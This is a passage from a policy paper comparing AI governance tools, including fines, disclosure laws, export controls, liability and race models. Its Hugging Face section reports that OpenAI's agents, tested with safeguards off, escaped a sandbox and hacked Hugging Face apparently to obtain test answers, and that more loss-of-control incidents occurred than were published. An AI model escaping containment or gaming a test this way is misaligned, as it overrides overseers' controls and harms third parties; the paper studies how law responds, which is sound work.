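Comparing this with the other instruments takes several assumptions:

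- Regulators impose the maximum penalty, for a single violation.
- Refusing adds 10 percentage points to the chance of each penalty, exclusion or suspension.
- Half of any lost sales would have been profit.
- The company has one federal contract worth $200 million a year, the full value of Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon.
- Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain costs $2 billion in sales, the lowest reading of Anthropic's own claim.
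- A suspension under export controls lasts 18 days, as in June 2026, and stops a fifth of the company's sales, which comes to about $200 million.
- The company buys $1 billion of servers in Virginia and saves $53 million in sales tax.

| Instrument | Loss if the government acts | Assumed chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act fine | $600 million | 10% | $60 million |
| SB 53 fine | $1 million | 10% | $100,000 |
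| RAISE or SB 315 fine for a repeat violation | $3 million | 10% | $300,000 |
| Loss of the federal contract | $100 million | 10% | $10 million |
| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | $1 billion | 10% | $100 million |
| Suspension under export controls | $100 million | 10% | $10 million |
| Virginia's exemption, as it stands | none | n/a | none |
| Virginia's exemption with a safety condition | $53 million | 100% | $53 million |
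| White House Accord | none | n/a | none |

Virginia attaches no safety condition to its tax exemption, so a developer can refuse a safety measure and still receive it. If the state added such a condition, the exemption would put almost as much pressure on this company as the AI Act's fine. The fine is far larger, but a regulator has to discover and prove a violation, whereas the company would have to show that it qualifies for the exemption. The last column assumes that the state would properly check the company's evidence.

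The order near the top depends on the assumed chance of enforcement in Europe. If that chance is below about 9%, the AI Act falls behind the conditional tax exemption, and below 1.7% it also falls behind the loss of one federal contract. Above 17%, it overtakes exclusion by the Pentagon. The state fines stay far below the AI Act under any plausible assumption about enforcement. Even a $3 million fine that was sure to be imposed would outweigh the AI Act only if the chance of a European fine were under 0.5%. The state fines could move up if a court counted hundreds of violations, because the penalties could then reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

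Nobody has good evidence for the 10% figure. Wilson Sonsini considers it difficult to predict how the AI Office will use its powers, and notes that models already on the market in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The chance of a fine for a violation that involves only those models is therefore close to zero until then. The Commission has shown that it will fine an American technology company, since The Next Web reported that it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026. President Trump responded by threatening "substantial" tariffs, according to the same report, which makes the next fine more expensive for Europe. In California, a spokesperson for the Attorney General told Fortune (2026) that the office was committed to enforcement, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating OpenAI's alleged violation of SB 53 that February.

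The chance also varies between duties under the same law. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is punishable in itself. The Commission can prove that a company missed a deadline much more easily than that its safeguards were inadequate. The AI Act probably gives developers a stronger reason to answer questions than to make their models safer.

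An order to withdraw a model could matter as much as a fine. If the company made a fifth of its sales in Europe and lost them all for three months, it would lose $1 billion in sales and $500 million in profit, which is close to the maximum fine.

The table shows how strong an incentive each instrument can create, but not whether it favors safety. The largest figure comes from the Pentagon punishing a developer for keeping restrictions on its model, which discourages at least some safety measures. The conditions in Trump's purchasing order concern accuracy and political neutrality. Only the AI Act and the threat of an export control suspension now combine a demand for more safety with an expected loss of more than $1 million.

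Developers also have reasons for safety that the formula omits, including private lawsuits, their reputation and the views of their staff. SB 53's fines may be too small to change this kind of calculation, but a company that already wants to publish its safety practices needs little extra incentive.

### The Hugging Face breach as a common test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the company had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous requests and confined its agents to an environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. According to AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt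 OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has stressed that Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

The table compares what each instrument required with what it is publicly known to have produced.

| Instrument | Duty to prevent the breach | Duty to report it | Power or duty to investigate | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | yes, unless the research exemption applies | probably | Commission may investigate, with formal powers since 2 August | early briefing, then formal questions |
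| SB 53 | only through OpenAI's own framework | no, according to a state official | none specific to such an incident | no required report |
| RAISE Act | not yet in force | not yet in force | not yet in force | none |
| SB 315 audits | none | none | first audits due from 2028 | none |
| Purchasing rules | none | none | none | none |
| Grants and tax exemptions | none | none | none | none |
| Testing agreements | none | none known | government may test models | nothing published |
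| White House Accord | signed after the breach | none | outside audits promised | new promise to prevent such hacks |

The purchasing conditions and subsidies have other aims, so their empty rows are not failures. But those rows show how much a government leaves out when it buys or subsidises AI without asking about security. An agency could, for example, require its suppliers to secure their test environments and report any escape from them.

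#### What Europe learned

Under the AI Act, the duty to report depends on whether the breach was a "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in that definition vague or undefined. The breach caused no known deaths and no known disruption of critical infrastructure, so a duty under the Act itself would have to rest on harm to property or a violation of fundamental rights rules. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI had also signed the Code of Practice, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches separately.

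OpenAI and Anthropic each told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to an official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. At that point the Commission could not yet force them to answer. The Act may therefore have produced an early report without the threat of a fine, although it failed to get training summaries from some companies that way. But Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes the briefings as voluntary, and OpenAI had little to gain from silence once Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

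According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes reporting a little less risky for companies, so one that is unsure whether an incident qualifies can report it anyway.

The Commission later asked about the containment failure in July that caused the breach. Constantin reported that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the Commission had used its first formal requests to ask whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the questions led either company to change anything.

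#### Why California received no required report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena reached a similar but more cautious conclusion, which also applies to New York and Illinois, where the definition of a critical safety incident is the same. Only the category for deceptive models could cover the breach, and they thought the hardest condition to meet in that category was a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

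They also noted that the laws require a report only if a model was deceptive and showed a greater risk of catastrophe, but a developer may need to investigate before it can tell whether either is true. Developers can therefore most easily leave out the events that nobody understands yet, which are the ones regulators most need to hear about.

The public might not have learned much from a required report anyway. Arnold and Llerena note that existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary, and SB 53 (text on Counsel Stack) exempts incident reports from California's public records law. State officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

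#### What older laws produced

The strongest formal responses in the United States used laws that are not specific to AI. By 1 October, Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* also reported that attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, were seeking information about the hack, and that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI developers more widely. In November, Bonta sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition.

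His investigation seems to have uncovered more incidents than OpenAI had chosen to publish. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators there had been more than 80. If so, the public knew of about a third of them, though not all were necessarily successful attacks.

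The civil penalties could be small. If each of the two defendants committed 80 violations, penalties of $2,500 per violation would total $400,000. The court orders Bonta wants could matter far more.

Salamon expected tools that rely on existing systems, such as the courts, to be less effective than ones with their own administration. The breach gives a reason to doubt this when technology changes quickly. The legislators who wrote SB 53 had to predict which incidents would matter, and their definition did not cover this one. Public nuisance law is broad enough for Bonta to try it on an event that no legislator had described. He was also in court before the Commission had opened formal proceedings. But a nuisance lawsuit comes after the harm, and a judge may decide that the old law does not apply.

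Much of what the public knows was disclosed without any legal requirement. Hugging Face reported its own break-in, OpenAI published an account, and METR investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. In a future attack, the victim may be less able to detect it and the developer may be less willing to explain it.

### Does politics favour the tools that are hardest to manage?

Salamon saw a paradox in how policy-makers choose tools. Fragmented political power, complicated problems, distrust of government and a preoccupation with efficiency all push them towards tools that are indirect, invisible and automatic. Such tools defuse opposition and avoid enlarging the public sector, but he thought they were also the hardest to manage and to keep focused on their public purpose. When they disappoint, people trust government even less, and politicians choose more of them.

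Salamon's own ratings support this claim for directness and visibility but not for automaticity. Salamon rates indirect and invisible tools high on political support and low on manageability, as the claim requires. But he rates highly automatic tools as fairly easy to manage and only moderate on political support, lower than the least automatic tools.

The AI cases show a similar pattern. Of the ten instruments in the first table, six have low visibility, three have low directness and only one, Virginia's exemption, has high automaticity. These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the exact counts matter less than the large gap between visibility and automaticity.

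Illinois's audits fit the claim best because they are indirect, invisible and hard for the state to check. The White House Accord fits almost as well, since it leaves the work to the companies and has no published monitoring plan.

Virginia's exemption fits the political half of the claim but not the half about management. It grew while legislators had little idea of its cost. Yet it is easy to run, because companies just don't pay the tax. Keeping it focused on its purpose is harder, since the state cannot easily tell which data centres would have come without it.

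The EU's AI Act and the American testing agreements do not fit this pattern well. The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models itself, even though power in the EU is more fragmented than in most countries, which would predict an indirect tool. The Commission added 38 people to the AI Office in the summer of 2026, according to Financial Express. In the United States, government employees test models themselves, which is as direct as any tool in the comparison. The testing has struggled mainly because of a small budget and unstable leadership.

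Legislative drafts are better evidence of political pressure than the final laws, because they show what politicians gave up. California dropped compulsory audits from SB 53, and both California and New York cut their maximum fines by 90%. These changes made the laws less coercive. Dropping the audits also made California's law more direct, which is the opposite of what Salamon's claim predicts. Resistance to coercion explains these changes better than a preference for indirect tools.

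That resistance can weaken after an accident. In September 2026, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, but later backed the stronger laws in New York and Illinois, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation.

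One explanation is that these laws give developers what Salamon called a "piece of the action". Developers write their own safety frameworks, and in Illinois they will choose their own auditors, so they can accept a stricter law without losing much control. OpenAI gives a different reason, which is that it wants states to adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. That would also spare it from following fifty different laws. Both explanations could be true, and neither assumes that legislators prefer tools that are hard to manage.

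The way these measures were funded gives the clearest support for Salamon's view of visibility. The federal plan for shared research computing shrank to a small pilot, and SB 53 includes no money to build California's public cluster, while Virginia gave up far more in tax revenue without an annual vote. Legislators will also accept new administrative work if its cost stays out of the budget, as in New York and Illinois, which charge large developers for running their laws.

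## Where the four dimensions fail

A policy tool can be rated correctly on all four dimensions and still not work as the ratings predict. Salamon called his predictions hypotheses, and the AI cases suggest several ways they can go wrong. His scales also omit uncertain harm and competition between developers, which are easier to study with economic models.

### Design can matter more than type

Salamon rated types of tool, but much of a law's effect depends on details that vary within a type. California's legislators cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, but the law would count as a labelling requirement of medium coerciveness with either fine. Staffing can matter just as much. State auditors found many more potential violations of New York City's hiring algorithm law than city officials had found at the same companies, although Salamon's ratings for the law would be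 the same in both cases.

Linder and Peters (1989) complained in *Instruments of Government* that tools within a broad class may differ from each other as much as the classes do. They were criticising four-class schemes such as Christopher Hood's, but finer schemes can have the same problem. Suppose five mandates prevent between 10% and 70% of the harm they target, and five disclosure laws prevent between 5% and 60%. The average mandate may prevent more, but someone choosing by type could pick a mandate that prevents 10% over a disclosure law that prevents 60%.

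Salamon's scales also leave out precision, or how accurately a tool reaches the people or products it targets. In the earlier research that Linder and Peters reviewed, precise tools intruded less on everyone else and so provoked less opposition, but they were more complicated and cost more to run. A training-compute threshold is simple and cheap for officials to apply but imprecise, because it misses dangerous models trained with less compute and catches harmless ones trained with more.

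Salamon noted that tools vary within a type. A contract for a major weapons system, for example, is less direct than one for an off-the-shelf product, because the government has to leave more to the contractor's discretion. An analyst can also rate a particular law instead of its type, and by that method New York's RAISE Act is less automatic than SB 53. Rating the type helps before anyone has drafted a law, when there is no threshold or penalty to examine.

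However, rating each law separately loses much of the framework's appeal. Salamon's premise was that a tool creates similar pressures wherever a government applies it, so experience with housing loans or river pollution could offer lessons for a new field. The more a prediction depends on the details of one law, the less that experience can support it.

### Bundled and mislabelled laws

Lascoumes and Le Gales (2007) note in *Understanding Public Policy through Its Instruments* that policies rarely use only one instrument. SB 53 has one set of ratings, which treats it as a labelling requirement, but it contains at least four tools.

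| Part of SB 53 | Closest tool on Salamon's list | Coerciveness | Automaticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and reports | labelling requirements | medium | medium |
| Follow the published framework | social regulation | high | medium |
| Do not punish whistleblowers | social regulation, which employees can enforce in court | high | high |
| Plan a public computing cluster | direct government | low | low |

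The law's overall coerciveness rating of medium fits only the first of these parts. A medium rating can describe a law that is moderately coercive throughout or one that combines strict duties with a plan that binds no company, and these two types of law need different kinds of enforcement.

Labels can also obscure what a tool is for. Linder and Peters cited farm price supports, which look like insurance against bad weather but seem mainly to give farmers income in lean years. They suggested that some tools may keep their political support only while such a function stays vague. Specialists who try to look past the labels disagree on how many tools there are, and Salamon cited counts of 10, 16, 36 and 63. In AI, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and two courts then disagreed about whether officials had acted over a contract dispute or to punish the company for criticising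 them.

Salamon's method of breaking a tool into its elements deals with much of this. An analyst can use it to rate each part of a law separately, whatever the law is called. This takes more work but avoids misleading averages.

The four dimensions don't determine which function is the main one when a tool has several. Linder and Peters thought that the analyst's own purpose might be the only basis for deciding. Two careful people could therefore classify the same law differently without either making a mistake.

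### Tools that strengthen, repeat or undercut each other

In 1998, Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky published a book on environmental policy that argued for combining instruments. Their approach became known as smart regulation, and one of its design principles is to prefer complementary mixes over single instruments (Gunningham and Sinclair 2017, *Smart Regulation*). In *Regulatory pluralism*, Gunningham and Sinclair argue that every instrument has weaknesses and none suits every problem, so governments should use additional instruments to make up for the weaknesses of the first.

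Pairs of tools can interact in different ways. Suppose one tool alone would prevent 20 accidents a year and another alone would prevent 10.

- The pair is complementary if the two together prevent more than 30.
- It is redundant if they prevent about 20, the same as the better tool alone.
- It is conflicting if they prevent fewer than 20.

A result between 20 and 30 means that the tools partly overlap, which is probably common.

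Disclosure and audits probably complement each other. An auditor in Illinois needs a developer's safety framework to check the company against, and readers have more reason to believe an audited framework. California's and New York's disclosure duties are closer to redundant, since adapting a framework written for one state to the other adds little safety. Having both laws would matter if a court struck one down.

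Export controls can both complement and conflict with testing agreements. The threat of a suspension may persuade companies to sign an agreement but discourage them from sharing much under it.

The order in which a regulator uses its tools also matters. In an enforcement pyramid, the regulator starts with advice and persuasion, and moves up to penalties only for companies that do not respond. Gunningham and Sinclair, in *Regulatory Pluralism and Regulatory Mix*, describe smart regulation as an attempt to build on this idea by involving businesses and other third parties. Rating advice on its own would miss that it may work better when companies know a penalty could follow, even if the regulator rarely imposes one.

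Salamon noticed that programmes increasingly used "suites" of tools, and he hoped skilled managers would blend penalties and rewards to suit each case. But he offered no way to work out a combination's rating from the ratings of its parts. Averaging them does not work, because a voluntary agreement backed by a rarely used ban is not simply half as coercive as the ban. Rating every pair separately is also unrealistic, because the ten AI instruments in the comparison make 45 pairs and there is hardly any evidence on most of them.

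A single rating can still narrow the search for a complementary tool. Illinois's audits rate low on directness, and the main danger is that nobody in government sees what the auditor missed. A sensible second tool would therefore have government staff repeat some of the checks.

### How people read a tool

Linder and Peters argued that officials choose tools according to how they perceive them, and that training and workplace partly shape those perceptions. They expected lawyers to think first of legal rules and contracts, and economists of taxes, spending and other incentives. They also cited Steven Kelman's 1981 study of environmental policy, which found that few decision-makers could justify their preferred tools in any detail. Most fell back on vague ideology or on what they already knew.

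The same could be true of whoever fills in a table of ratings. Linder and Peters proposed that researchers ask policy-makers to compare tools, and listed 23 instruments and eight criteria for the purpose. Their article reports no results, so it is better evidence of a gap in the research than of how much perceptions matter.

They were writing about the people who design and choose tools, but companies interpret tools too. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen describes the EU's AI Act as a source of legal certainty, while Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice partly because it saw legal uncertainty. Such differences can affect how much a regulator learns from an information request. A company that sees the request as the first step towards a fine will have lawyers check every answer, while one that expects a technical discussion may volunteer more.

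A defender of Salamon could reply that perceptions mainly explain why a government picks a tool, while his ratings concern what happens afterwards. This reply is convincing for tools that require little cooperation. For example, a provider whose model passes the AI Act's compute threshold has to notify the Commission whatever it thinks of the rule. The reply is much less convincing for testing agreements, where the company decides how much access to offer.

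### How a tool changes politics

Lascoumes and Le Gales reject the idea that instruments are neutral devices waiting for someone to use them. In their view, each one carries an idea of how the state should relate to the people it governs, and has effects that its designers may not have intended. They describe three:

- inertia, because people organise their work around the instrument and it becomes hard to abandon;
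- a particular representation of the issue, because the instrument supplies the categories that people use to describe it;
- a particular explanation of the problem, because the instrument makes some causes look more important than others.

Their main example is statistics. In nineteenth-century debates about social conditions, even the fiercest critics of statistics eventually had to argue in statistical terms.

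Compute thresholds may be having similar effects in AI policy. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) shows that the same threshold, 10²⁶ operations, appears in a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed in 2024, in California's vetoed SB 1047 and in SB 53. New York and Illinois also adopted it. Meanwhile, developers introduced reasoning models, which do more of their computing while answering a question, so training compute has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. The threshold may also lead legislators to associate danger with size and pay less attention to small models built for risky purposes.

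However, these states may have kept the number simply because a shared definition saves work. The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe what the states would have written if the first proposals had used another measure.

The charge that Salamon ignored politics is also only partly fair. He recognised that the choice of tool helps decide which interests shape a programme, and he made political support one of his criteria. Lascoumes and Le Gales acknowledge that his work covers some political dimensions, but warn that writing on the "new governance", his name for government through third parties, can hide unequal power. His framework is weakest on what happens once a tool has been in use long enough to change what people argue about.

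### Information in every tool

The political scientist Peter John questions whether information is a separate kind of tool. In *All tools are informational now* (2022), he points out that a new law or tax rate can change behaviour only after people find out about it. Governments can shape this communication whether they order, pay or persuade, so the tools may differ less than the usual lists suggest. John still thinks the lists are useful, and presents his argument as a second step after classification.

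He is mostly concerned with messages from the state to the public. For frontier AI, the harder problem is getting information from companies to the state. A purchasing condition relies on documents from the vendor, and a duty to reduce risk relies largely on the developer's own tests. The European Commission learned of some incidents from the press even though companies had a legal duty to report serious ones.

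A government needs information to enforce a mandate, so it cannot choose a mandate instead of disclosure. Scoring each tool separately on Salamon's scales may also undervalue disclosure laws. SB 53, for example, might do little to change developers' conduct directly but give legislators the facts they need to write a better law, and that benefit would appear in the later law's results.

The distinction between a mandate and an information requirement is still useful because different conduct violates each one. A company with poor precautions could comply with a pure information requirement by describing them honestly, but that would not satisfy Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires the provider to mitigate the risks as well as report on them.

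### Ratings go out of date

Salamon noticed that a change in accounting rules can make a tool more visible. He also described a study of American federal grants in which strict guidelines at first provoked more resistance than cooperation from recipient governments. The two sides began to collaborate as professionals took up key posts at both levels of government. A manageability rating based on the early years of these grants would have been too low for the later years.

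Such changes happen much faster in frontier AI. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and was already on GPT-5.6 by the summer. Even a fixed rule can start to cover different companies. When policy-makers proposed the 10²⁶ threshold in 2023, a training run of that size cost about $100 million, according to O'Keefe and Frazier. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost $25 million in 2027, and many more companies could reach the threshold without any change in the law. SB 53 limits this effect by applying its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

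Salamon credited indirect tools with flexibility, because the government can start a new initiative without creating a whole administrative structure to run it. But he also observed that they require more planning, since a contract has to settle in advance many details that an agency could handle internally as they came up. Because new models arrive every few months, the extra planning may matter more than the flexibility. A government tester can add a question on the day a new model arrives, while an agency that relies on a contractor may first have to renegotiate the contract.

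A defender of the four dimensions can answer most of this criticism by dating the ratings and revising them when circumstances change. The AI Act rates low on automaticity today, for example, but the rating should rise if European standards bodies produce standards that the Commission can rely on.

### Rules that wait for compliance software

AI may also make rules cheaper to follow. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, including safety tests, monitoring for incidents and drafting reports. But software cannot guard a data centre's doors, replace the people in a test that requires human judgement, or shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a company releases its model weights.

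O'Keefe and Frazier generally take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI, but they jointly propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a rule inactive until software can do much of the compliance work at an acceptable price.

Their example is a ban on exporting certain model weights without permission. It would cover a model if the computing for its training cost more than $10 million, and if the model either made an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen or cut the cost of doing so by 50%. The comparison is with someone who has only the internet. Human experts do much of this testing now, which a large company can manage but a small one may not be able to afford. The ban would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed that could:

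- determine whether the ban covers a model;
- wrongly flag no more than 1% of the models outside the ban, and miss no more than 1% of those inside it;
- serve every affected company on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per evaluation;
- produce a summary that a person could easily check.

The figures are placeholders for legislators to change.

The trigger's clear advantage over compute and revenue thresholds is that it would limit the cost for every company under the rule. Those thresholds spare small companies but do not directly reduce the cost for the companies they cover. The trigger would also show software developers that compliance tools will have customers. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators could treat proper use of an approved tool as evidence of compliance, unless the company had manipulated the tool or given it misleading information.

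A model could develop a harmful ability before the software that tests for it exists, which would leave the rule inactive when the public needed it. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this risk, and also warn that someone could use the automated test's scores to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens.

The accuracy requirement would also be difficult to verify. A test that misses 1% of dangerous models has a 0.99ⁿ chance of catching n of them in a row. That chance falls below 5% only at 299 models, so the government would need to see the test catch 299 dangerous models in a row before it could be 95% confident that the true miss rate was no higher than 1%. That many dangerous models may not exist, and creating them would itself be risky. The Secretary could accept weaker evidence, but whether a test met the 1% limit would then be partly a guess.

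O'Keefe and Frazier use "automated" to mean that software does the work, while Salamon used "automatic" to mean that a tool relies on an existing structure instead of a special administration. Their example would probably rate low on Salamon's scale at first, because the Commerce Department would have to judge the software, its price and its availability. The ban would also start only when an official makes a decision. The rating could rise if a competitive market for compliance software developed, but a market with only a few vendors could keep prices high.

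Cheaper compliance would also make Salamon's prediction about efficiency out of date, even though his rating of coerciveness would still be correct. A ban is equally coercive whether it costs a company $10,000 or $10 million to follow, because it forbids the same thing. But the economists' objection that mandates waste society's money would be much weaker at the lower cost.

### Questions to ask before choosing a tool

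A defender of Salamon can give up the claim that ratings predict results and still use his dimensions to find problems early. Together with what they leave out, they suggest these questions:

- What would the tool stop a developer from doing, and how much would it cost the developer to refuse?
- Who would do the work, and could the government check it without relying on them?
- Which existing body or market would run the tool, and does it have the skills and the motive to do so?
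- Who would pay, and would legislators see the cost?
- Would a different threshold, penalty or staffing level change any of these answers?
- Does the law contain other tools that need their own answers?
- Would the tool strengthen, repeat or undercut the ones already in force?
- Would it make developers more or less willing to share what they know?
- What change in models, prices or compliance software should prompt a review?

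Suppose Virginia wanted to limit its data centre tax exemption to developers with adequate safety practices. The exemption rates high on automaticity because the existing sales tax system runs it, but that rating doesn't account for the skills the new condition would require. Tax officials are not equipped to judge whether a developer has tested a model properly. The state would need a specialist body or a trustworthy outside auditor, and the exemption would lose much of the simplicity that made it attractive.

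## Economic models and scoring rubrics as other ways to compare

Salamon's four dimensions describe a tool but leave out the harm it addresses. A rule against releasing models that can design pathogens and a rule against misleading chatbot advertisements could get identical ratings, although a failure of the first might kill thousands. In several economic models, the size and likelihood of the harm help determine which tool is better. AI policy researchers have instead written rubrics for sorting or grading laws and proposals.

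### Liability after harm or rules before it

A government can make companies pay for harm after it happens or require precautions in advance. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine which works better. If a developer with $160 billion in assets contributed to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, it could not pay for all the harm.

- Knowledge of the risk mostly favours liability. The developer understands its model better than officials do, and will use that knowledge if it expects to pay for harm. Officials may know more about likely attackers, however.
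- Ability to pay favours rules. The developer can lose at most $160 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the other $840 billion.
- The chance of escaping a lawsuit also favours rules if the harm is hard to trace. Investigators might never learn that someone designed a pathogen with a particular model's help.
- Administrative cost favours liability, because courts act only after harm, while a regulator needs staff every year. The saving is tiny compared with $1 trillion.

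For a harm of this size, the second and third considerations outweigh the others. Shavell similarly concluded that governments should directly constrain serious hazards to health and the environment.

His formal version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), shows how far liability falls short. Let x be a company's spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm. Society does best when the company minimises

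x + p(x) × h

but a company that faces only liability minimises

x + p(x) × q × min{h, y}

where q is the chance that someone sues after an accident, y is the company's assets, and min{h, y} is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Suppose p(x) = 0.1/(1 + x), with x in billions of dollars, so that a company taking no care has a 10% chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe.

| Situation | Spending on care | Chance of catastrophe | Spending plus expected harm |
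|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | $9 billion | 1% | $19 billion |
| Liability, lawsuit certain | $3 billion | 2.5% | $28 billion |
| Liability, one-in-four chance of a lawsuit | $1 billion | 5% | $51 billion |
| Neither liability nor rules | $0 | 10% | $100 billion |

Regulation's weakness in the model is that the regulator cannot tell how dangerous each developer is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. If half the developers could cause $1 trillion of harm and half could cause $250 billion, the best single standard would require spending about $6.9 billion on care, whereas the first group should spend $9 billion and the second $4 billion.

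Shavell therefore stressed that using both tools is generally better than using one, and repeated this conclusion in the published version, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984). The standard sets a minimum, and the threat of a lawsuit leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. But this advantage disappears when companies' assets are small enough compared with the harm, or when lawsuits are unlikely enough. In the example, liability never leads a company to spend more than $3 billion, so it adds nothing to a $6.9 billion standard. Liability would still work well for harms the developer can pay for, such as the Hugging Face breach.

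The argument for dropping liability in the extreme case depends on the regulator getting the standard right. Shavell assumed that the regulator knows how care reduces the chance of an accident and that companies must meet the standard to operate. Nobody knows that relationship for an AI catastrophe, and regulators cannot easily check a developer's precautions. If a mistaken regulator required only $500 million of care, the threat of a lawsuit could still get the developer to spend $3 billion. That is a good reason to keep liability even where it is redundant in the model.

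In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the risk that companies do not. A rule can then correct for companies underestimating the danger. The National Security Agency's classified hacking benchmark could support such a rule, although developers' participation is voluntary.

A later model, which also does not concern AI, gives another reason for rules. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, assume that courts make mistakes, so even a careful company may lose a lawsuit. This risk discourages companies from entering a market or inventing something useful. If society gains more from innovation than the innovator does, it can be worth collecting information about risks early and basing safety standards on it. On this view, a clear rule could encourage AI development by making the legal consequences easier to predict. Europe's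 Article 55 is still too vague to offer much of that benefit.

Legal scholars disagree about how useful liability is for governing AI. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites Gabriel Weil, who considers it the most suitable tool, and Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who stress its limits and prefer stronger transparency requirements. Shavell's model suggests that its usefulness depends on the type of harm.

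### A price or a fixed limit

A government that acts in advance can put a price on dangerous conduct or limit the amount of it. Salamon would rate the price as less coercive, but his scales cannot show when it is the better choice. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when it is, for a regulator that does not know how much compliance will cost.

Suppose a regulator wants developers to give up some hazardous experiments. It can charge a fee for each experiment and let developers decide how many to run, or it can fix the number they must give up. Weitzman's approximation is

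Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Δ is the expected net benefit of the price minus that of the limit, so a negative number favours the limit.
- B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit, or how much the benefit of giving up one more experiment changes as developers give up more. It is normally negative.
- C″ is the slope of the marginal cost, or how much more each further experiment costs to give up. It is positive.
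- σ² is the variance of the marginal cost around the regulator's estimate, which measures how uncertain the cost is.

If B″ = −3, C″ = 1 and σ² = 4, then Δ = 4 × (−3 + 1)/(2 × 1²) = −4. The limit is better by 4 units of net benefit.

A simple example gives the same result. If the marginal cost is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower than expected, its variance is 4. Under the limit, developers give up the planned number of experiments whether the cost is high or low. Under the fee, they give up two fewer when the cost is high and two more when it is low. This saves 2 in costs on average, because developers cut back most when doing so costs least. But it also lowers the average benefit by 6, because the two missing cuts would have been worth much more than the two extra ones. The fee therefore produces an average net loss of 4 compared with the limit.

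With a flatter benefit slope of B″ = −0.5, Δ would be +1 and the fee would be better. Greater uncertainty about cost increases the magnitude of Δ but never changes which tool is better, because that depends on whether marginal benefit falls faster than marginal cost rises.

The limit is better when a harm has a dangerous threshold. If a few experiments too many could lead to a disaster, the regulator should not let the number vary with developers' costs. A fee suits harms that grow steadily, such as spam. Nobody has reliable estimates of either slope for frontier AI, so the formula shows what a regulator should find out but does not settle the choice.

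Much of AI law also lacks a unit that a regulator could price. The EU cannot, for example, charge a developer for each missing unit of "adequate" cybersecurity. Training compute is countable, but the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is not a limit in Weitzman's sense, because developers may cross it if they accept the duties that follow. Virginia's tax exemption does change the price of computing, but it lowers it.

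### Penalties and rewards in a race

Shavell and Weitzman left out an important pressure on developers, the fear of losing to a less careful rival. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), The Anh Han and colleagues modelled developers racing for a large prize. Developers that skip safety precautions move faster but risk a disaster that destroys their gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

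A simplified version with two developers shows the problem. Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is worth 100 a year to a winner working at the safe speed. Let r be the chance of a disaster.

- If both are safe, each wins half the time and earns 50 on average.
- If both are unsafe, each earns 75 × (1 − r). They would both do better being safe if r is above 33%.
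- If only one is unsafe, it always finishes first. It earns 150 × (1 − r) on average and the safe developer earns nothing.

If a developer is equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe rival, being safe earns 25 on average and being unsafe earns 112.5 × (1 − r). Being safe earns more only if r is above about 78%.

| Chance of disaster | Better for both developers | What competition favours | Likely effect of a penalty for unsafe work |
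|---|---|---|---|
| below 33% | unsafe | unsafe | slows useful work |
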